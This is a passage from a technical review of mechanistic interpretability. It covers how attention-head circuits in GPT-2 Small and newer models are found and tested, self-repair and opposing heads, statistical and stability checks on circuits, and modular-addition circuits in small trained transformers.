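The total of 26 includes three weaker duplicate token and induction heads.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching backwards from the output. Their corrupted prompts kept the sentence but used three unrelated names.

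1. They patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching either of two others increased it. The first three gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. They also copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers.
2. They patched each head's path to the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. With these patched, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
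3. They patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which led to the duplicate token heads and the induction heads.
4. They patched the paths into the induction heads' keys, which led to the previous token heads.

The induction heads help pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, instead of playing their usual role of predicting the next word. To check this, the researchers patched in outputs from the duplicate token and induction heads that carried a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

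When the researchers replaced all other heads with averages, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. This figure covers only attention, because they left every MLP layer in place. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

If the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they mentioned "John" a third time instead, it preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time.

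Patching whole heads would have revealed much less. Zhang and Nanda tried it with prompts that changed only the second "John", and detected one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every version of the method.

### Heads that step in when others are removed

Removing the Nobel circuit's only attention head takes the logit for "Prize" to 0. When the researchers removed all three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again with those heads removed and found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output.

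They selected the eight heads with the largest effect and checked what each does in the undamaged model. Four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. So "backup" describes what these heads do after the removal, since they don't all share one function before it.

Backup heads make the name movers look less important in patching results than they are, much as one input of an OR connection can hide the loss of the other. The backups are also easy to miss, since many contribute little until the name movers are gone. Researchers can address this by removing the known heads together and searching again. Each repeat requires another full sweep, and the method works only once they have found the main heads. The new search is also run on a damaged model, so a backup head found this way may do little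 in an ordinary run.

The original explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more direct cause of the backup behavior in the weights of GPT-2 Small. When name movers copy a name, their output makes the backup heads attend to that name less. Removing the name movers also removes this inhibition, and the backup heads copy the name instead.

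Backup heads may not exist to replace other heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that some of them move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. Backup heads also start moving names if researchers give them the residual stream as it was before the name movers acted. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer refines the model's answer, so a later head will do a task if no earlier head has done it. But they note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so this explanation can describe only part of what a model does.

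### How a contribution of 10 can show as 3

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair on 1,209 factual prompts by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond.

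McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later components, which could make the total effect larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

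With invented numbers, a head that contributes 10 can lose 70% of its visible effect in two ways:

| Contribution to the logit | Backup: intact | Backup: head removed | Erasure: intact | Erasure: head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A later component | 0 | 7 | −7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

In both cases the head's direct effect is 10, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 3. With backup, the later component starts adding to the logit only when the head is removed. With erasure, it cancels most of the head's output in the intact model and stops when the head is removed. A researcher can tell the two apart by checking what the later component contributes in the intact model. In an ordinary run, the head and the later component together add 3 to the logit if there is erasure, while with backup the head adds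 the full 10.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation. Attention layers compensated more after ablations early in the network. When the ablation was as late as layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less than usual.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it varied so much from token to token that we can't correct for it by multiplying the measured effect by a fixed factor. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M,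 no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem manageable, because 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda agree that a search for important components will mostly still work, since a few components matter far more than the rest. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, because two equally important ones can be repaired by different amounts, leaving one inside the circuit and the other outside.

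Path patching avoids this problem by holding the later component at its value from the intact run. The logit then falls by the full 10 in both halves of the table. But this takes a run for every path of interest, and each run measures only the effect along that path. A head that acts mainly through later heads, such as an S-inhibition head, has almost no direct effect on the answer, so a researcher who measured only direct effects would miss it.

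### Repair by arithmetic

Some self-repair involves no backup or eraser. Before the final logits, a transformer applies a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a close relative) that divides the residual stream by a number $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose only route is straight to the output, Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's logit as

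$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 20, the head contributes 1 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.62. A 2% change in scale has hidden 38% of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

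Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect, as a rough average across many layers. Zero ablation can make the rescaling worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with zeros shrank the scale on all the tokens they examined, while replacing it with resampled values did so on 91%. They suggest either freezing the scale at its original value or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing takes little compute, but it doesn't affect backup or erasure, and the frozen scale no longer fits the vector the network is normalising.

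A second kind of arithmetic repair occurs inside attention heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the value 1 and ignores a third holding 0. The head outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, the softmax still makes the weights add up to 1, so the second position gets all the attention and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores.

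This also defeats gradients. If $z$ is the output logit, $a_j$ the attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on the logit, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

In the example, the first two positions have the same $g$, so their difference is 0, and the third has a weight of 0. Every term is therefore 0, and attribution patching would treat both scores as unimportant. In language models with up to 9 billion parameters, Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

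To fix this, Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax at a higher temperature when calculating gradients, which evens out the weights. They chose a temperature of 2. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, this raises the third to about 0.09, so the difference between that position and the others counts for more in the gradient. The method approximates the effect of removing several scores together, but it assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores, which they acknowledge may not hold.

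They combined the temperature change with a frozen normalisation scale and a correction for multiplied inputs. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the combined method had an average circuit performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients over inputs. The temperature change doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. A separate test used yes-or-no questions and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to measure how well the method identified which input words mattered. It scored 0.72 with or without the temperature change, but only 0.49 without the frozen scale. On circuit-model distance, the combined method did about as well as integrated gradients.

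### Heads that lower the right answer

Two heads in GPT-2 Small's names circuit, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, so noising either one improves the answer. In the Nobel circuit, no component lowers the logit of "Prize", so patching the clean run can only lower that logit or leave it unchanged.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does something useful on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression:

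1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit for "love", which helps the right word, "war".

To see how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it did except suppress such predictions. On web text, this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the output. They don't know why training produces such heads, but the heads may keep the model from becoming overconfident. On the names task, the word that earlier heads predict from the context happens to be right, so suppressing it works against the correct answer. Patching on that task alone can't show what the head is for. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

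Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the opposing heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the names task to these two heads. Backup heads therefore explain only part of why the drop was just 5%.

Patching can miss opposing heads when its effect is measured by the probability of the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave the original prompt's right answer a probability of only 0.03. Restoring an opposing head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, too little for head 11.10 to stand out. When they instead replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither of the two opposing heads. They detected both with the logit difference,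 which has no lower limit.

Opposing heads also distort faithfulness. Suppose three name movers each add 4 to the logit difference and one opposing head subtracts 4:

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 100% |
| Three name movers | 12 | 150% |
| Two name movers | 8 | 100% |
| Two name movers and the opposing head | 4 | 50% |

The second row exceeds 100% because it leaves out the opposing head. The third row is more misleading because it gets a perfect score while missing half the circuit. Adding the opposing head to the third row makes the circuit more accurate but halves the score.

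Conmy and colleagues propose measuring KL divergence instead, which penalises departures in either direction. However, it also picks up components that affect tokens unrelated to the task. It might not reveal the missing heads in the third row either. If those two heads changed only the logits for "Mary" and "John" and cancelled exactly on every prompt, the predictions would be identical with or without them. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, but Heimersheim and Nanda still describe opposing components as an unsolved problem.

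In many newer models, whole layers partly oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2, which means that if both additions are vectors of the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern on average.

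The effect is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Ablating a layer should therefore weaken the correction that follows, as in the erasure example, and make the layer look less important than its output suggests. The team didn't find the effect in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers worked out the names circuit, so newer models may show more of it than that circuit suggests.

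## Checking a circuit found in a real model

The 26 heads of the names circuit reproduce 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. But because some heads oppose the right answer, a circuit can score 100% and still omit half of the mechanism. A real model has no source program to show which heads belong in the circuit, so researchers test a proposed circuit for properties that a correct one should have. Increasingly, they also check whether repeating the search finds the same circuit.

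### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The benchmark MIB scales faithfulness so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The 87% for the names circuit instead comes from dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. If the logit difference is 1 for the empty circuit, 4 for the proposed circuit and 5 for the full model, MIB's measure gives 75% and simple division gives 80%. A high score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation.

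A complete circuit leaves out nothing that contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* checks this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model, and comparing the results. If $F$ is the score, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model, then for every subset $K$ of the circuit

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

A circuit that contains only head $A_1$ of the two-head OR gate fails this test, because removing $A_1$ changes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the model's output at 1. Passing the test would show that no component outside the circuit can replace the ones inside.

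A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other circuit components such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ gives a noticeably different score than removing $K$ alone. The definition needs $K$ because of cases like the OR gate, where removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing $A_1$ once $A_2$ is gone takes the output from 1 to 0.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers have to search for revealing ones instead of trying them all. They also have to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

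### Statistical tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids the search over subsets by using three statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit, and the circuit passes unless the data are strong evidence against that hypothesis.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < 0.1$.
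- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that the model's scores are statistically independent of the scores it gets with the circuit removed. If the circuit does all the work, what remains shouldn't track which prompts the full model does well on.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis, for each edge, is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. One unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail.

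They tested two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained networks.

| Circuit | Network | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Compiled | Identical output: pass | 1.000: pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list | Compiled | Identical output: pass | 1.000: pass | Pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | 3%: fail | 0.669: pass | Pass |
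| Python docstrings | 4 layers, attention only | 10%: fail | 0.01: fail | Unclear |
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 24%: fail | 0.01: fail | Fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 7%: fail | 0.000: fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

The compiled circuits pass every test, the circuits from tiny trained networks pass some, and the two from GPT-2 Small pass none. But the equivalence test can be too harsh, because it counts how often a circuit scores above or below the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The independence test can be too lenient. A p-value of 0.669 means that the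 test detected no leftover information, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

The tests also check only which edges belong in the circuit, so a researcher can find the right edges and still be wrong about what they do. Redwood Research studied induction in a model of the same design as the one here and found that the textbook account of what the induction heads read recovered only 35% of their effect.

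The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so both inputs of an OR gate would appear unnecessary. Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. Removing about half the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the names circuit had little effect on faithfulness. Redundancy within the circuit can't explain that result, because the removed edges were all missing at once.

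Two looser tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The names and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is less surprising than it may seem, because even a random circuit that large can easily omit an edge the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 20 particular edges and we include each edge with 90% probability, we include all 20 only 12% of the time. So the result shows that these circuits are far from arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

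The damage from removing a circuit was a poor check on its own. Replacing the values in the names circuit or the later-year circuit with values from corrupted prompts hurt faithfulness more than corrupting the entire model did. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Running the search again

Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat it as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so a different sample may give a different circuit. They drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset by picking prompts at random with replacement (bootstrapping), and reran a search based on attribution patching on each. Their models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

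Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared edges out of 100.

Much of the variation comes from the prompts. Exact measurements of edge effects in GPT-2 Small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then averages these noisy scores and applies a cut-off, so a small shift in an average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

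Other results from the same study need more careful interpretation. New datasets from the same generator gave a Jaccard index of 0.790 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799, so new prompts apparently changed the circuit less than resampling the original ones. But a bootstrapped dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them, so it acts like a smaller sample, and the paraphrasing figure excludes one of the three tasks. Changing the search settings had even larger effects. On the names task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit's overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.071. The circuits in that comparison were tiny, though, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they differed from one another.

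Better methods can reduce some of the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces an attribution method called CEAP. CEAP's circuits overlapped across resampled datasets at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and were comparably faithful.

A circuit's edges can also vary between searches even when the mechanism stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and searched three times in each condition for each model. In the largest model, the edges found by repeated searches within one band had a Jaccard index of only 0.385. The index was slightly lower between bands, at 0.366, and the difference was statistically reliable, so a researcher might have concluded that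 the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

When the team added the edges that appeared in only one condition to those that every condition shared, the added edges improved copying in the other bands 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to find a reliable core of edges and then add others that are interchangeable. Keeping only the edges that most runs select is a practical way to separate the two.

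### A circuit for every prompt

A search over a whole dataset averages over its prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

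Each prompt's circuit was the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and the task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of those prompt circuits. Li and Subramani then measured consistency, the share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. They also measured specificity, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

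| Components | Attribution method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts, but they also recur across tasks. Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task had an average of 0.23.

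Neurons show the reverse pattern. Few of them recur across a task's prompts, but ablating those few usually damages that task far more than other tasks. The exception is the names task, where ablating them left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so using a finer unit did not yield components that both recur across prompts and matter mainly to one task.

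The MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani ablated with zeros and reached the same conclusions with averages, but both methods erase far more than patching from a matched corrupted prompt would. The experiment therefore shows that deleting whole blocks is not a targeted intervention. A shared block could still do something different for each task, for instance with different features in superposition.

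A circuit of large components can be partly specific to its task. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Several mechanisms under one task name

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts in a dataset, a circuit search can merge them, and the faithfulness score may not show this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing addition prompts with prompts that list which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then ask what one of the boxes contains. They searched for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

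| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The circuit from the mixture does as well as each specialist circuit on that specialist's task, although the specialists fail on each other's tasks. Almost all of its edges (98%) also appear in at least one of the two specialist circuits, so the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

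The same can happen within a single task. The team wrote variants of four tasks, for example using two or three people in the names task, or asking about the first or the eighth box. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, which gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

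The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a failed transfer shows that a circuit can't do the other task under the test's ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that differences in edges are a poor guide to whether mechanisms differ.

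Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the prompts before searching. Their procedure, which they call data-driven circuit discovery, works like this:

1. Compute every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster them.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

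On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method was less reliable within tasks. It largely separated the variants in all seven no-transfer pairs, and in four of them the circuits each clearly covered a different variant. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, even though the researchers told the algorithm how many variants to look for. The team treats the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

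Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looks for the same kind of variation without deciding which edges are in the circuit. Every edge keeps a number, its average effect when ablated. For two subtasks $s$ and $s'$, Sun ranks the edges by these numbers and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the rankings. A model is $\varepsilon$-stable on a task if

$$\inf_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\,[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})] > \varepsilon$$

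where $S$ is a way of dividing the task into subtasks and $c_s$ is the list of edge effects on subtask $s$. The average correlation has to stay above $\varepsilon$ for every division considered.

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on addition, divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families, including one of sums with a longer first number and another of sums with a longer second number. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% when the two lengths were exchanged, whereas a model that had learned that $a + b = b + a$ should treat these two families alike.

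This is a promising link between circuits and behaviour, but the number of families depends on the threshold. There is only one family at 0.4, and most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79. A rank correlation over Gemma 2 2B's more than 79,000 edges also gives the many unimportant ones as much weight as the few that matter. The results show that circuits and accuracy vary together, but not that the change of circuit causes the errors.

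Whether a circuit should stay the same when the input changes depends on the change. In the small model phi-1.5, adding parentheses to expressions containing only "not" changed the circuit and lowered performance by 40%, although the parentheses didn't affect the answer. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a good model should process the expression differently with and without them.

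### Controls for a patching experiment

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses the kinds of controls that a careful study now includes. The model must continue a pattern of arbitrary words after seeing a few examples. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Earlier work had found a circuit with three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads turn words into roles, induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it.

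Wessel asked whether this circuit already works when the model has seen too few examples to do well. The experiment saves the heads' activations from a prompt with ten examples and patches them into a prompt with one example or none. With one example, patching all three groups of heads in Gemma 2 2B raised accuracy on ABA from about 17% to 88%.

The same jump could have more mundane explanations. Patching any heads from a better prompt might help, so Wessel patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. To test whether patching the induction heads just carries the answer word across, Wessel used a donor prompt with the same rule but entirely different words.

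| Model (ABA, one example) | No patch | All circuit heads | Random heads | Induction heads, same words | Induction heads, different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

Random heads do little or make things worse, which answers the first objection. The answer to the second depends on the model. In Llama, the donor with different words works just as well as the matched donor, so the induction heads there seem to carry the rule independently of the words. In Gemma it produces 69% of the matched donor's improvement, and in Qwen 52%, so some of the effect in those models depends on the particular words.

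Wessel's appendix requires the matched donor to beat both controls before attributing an effect to the circuit. Llama's induction heads would fail this requirement if it were applied literally, because the matched donor only ties with the donor whose words are shuffled. Yet that tie is the best evidence that the heads are abstract. The shuffled donor is therefore more useful for measuring what a patch carries than as a test the circuit must pass.

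A third control is needed because, with hundreds of heads to test, some will look important by chance. Wessel randomly flipped the sign of each prompt pair's score, averaged the scores for every head, and recorded the highest average in the network, repeating this 5,000 times. A head counted as significant only if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima. Wessel also used bootstrapping to estimate a margin of error for how similar the head rankings were across different numbers of examples.

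When the prompt contained no examples, Wessel could also patch it from either of two donors. An ABA donor steered the model towards one word and an ABB donor towards the other. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, it can't have determined the answer.

A single random set of components may score well by chance, so Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets. Li and Subramani matched their random sets to the circuit by component type as well as number, because an MLP block usually contributes more than an attention head. The scoring also has to match the claim. If a circuit is defined as a set of edges, but the test leaves every outgoing edge of the selected components intact, edges outside the circuit contribute to its score. In the copying experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

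Negative results also need a control, which small artificial networks can provide. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable difference between the mechanisms for rare and common words, but their method might have missed one. They therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference.

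### Useful without being unique

Researchers often reply to findings like these that a circuit can be useful even if it is incomplete and not the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, although their results are among the strongest evidence against uniqueness. They trained a mask to find a circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about twice as many as two random selections would. Each gave the right name on every test prompt with all other edges set to zero. They conclude that such circuits are real and causally relevant, but that nobody should call any one of them *the* mechanism.

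They also argue that both circuits are part of the model's normal operation and not backups, but their removal test makes this less clear. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. The second circuit did not take over, even though 1,193 of its edges were still in place and it had been perfect alone. Either the 96 shared edges are vital or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. The experiment shows that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task when researchers silence everything else, but it doesn't show that the model uses them all.

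The strength of the reply depends on how someone wants to use the circuit. A researcher can steer the answer by patching Wessel's heads, whether or not other heads could be used the same way. The copying circuits also support the reply, because their shared core explains nearly all of their performance even though the full list of edges changes with every search.

The reply fails when someone compares two circuits and infers that the model uses two mechanisms. Circuits from repeated searches on the same task can differ almost as much, so the researcher has to test each circuit on the other's prompts. The reply also fails when the aim is to remove one ability and keep the rest. The circuit then has to be specific to that ability, though it hardly matters whether it is unique. Ablating the heads and MLP blocks found for a task hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating those found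 for another task.

Completeness matters most when someone needs assurance, for instance that disabling a circuit has removed an unwanted behaviour. A faithful circuit doesn't provide that assurance if other components can produce the behaviour without it. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits from trained networks. After removing each circuit, they could still detect some trace of the task in every case except one, a circuit from a two-layer model.

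## How cleanly small and sparse trained networks compute

The circuits that researchers find in GPT-2 Small and larger models are partial and redundant, and they change with the prompts. This may be because large models have too many parts to follow, because training produces untidy solutions at any size, or because researchers are describing networks in the wrong units. Small trained networks help separate the effects of size from those of training, because a person can inspect every weight.

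### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers specified only the task, and the network learned its method during training.

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of the sum:

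$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit that depends on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct and is smaller for every other $c$.

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores 0.998 because its angle is off by only one 113th of a circle. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The one Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

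The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing a key frequency made the network perform worse. Keeping only the key frequencies improved its answers on unseen sums, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise.

The same network was much less tidy earlier in training. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and memorised them first. The circle method then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, long before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, eventually removed the memorised part. Patching the network halfway through training would have revealed two real mechanisms for the same sums.

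### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different transformer, with attention heads forced to weight all positions equally, learned a different algorithm. They called the new algorithm the Pizza and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock.

These networks also put numbers on circles, but they take the midpoint between $a$ and $b$ instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both equal 6, and both pairs have midpoints in the direction of 3. 9 + 9 also equals 6 on the clock, but its midpoint is at 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to detect that line.

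The method fails for 3 + 9, because the two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. In the network, the logit for $c$ at one frequency is roughly proportional to

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is zero for opposite points. A pair that is opposite at one frequency is usually not opposite at another, so using several frequencies avoids most errors.

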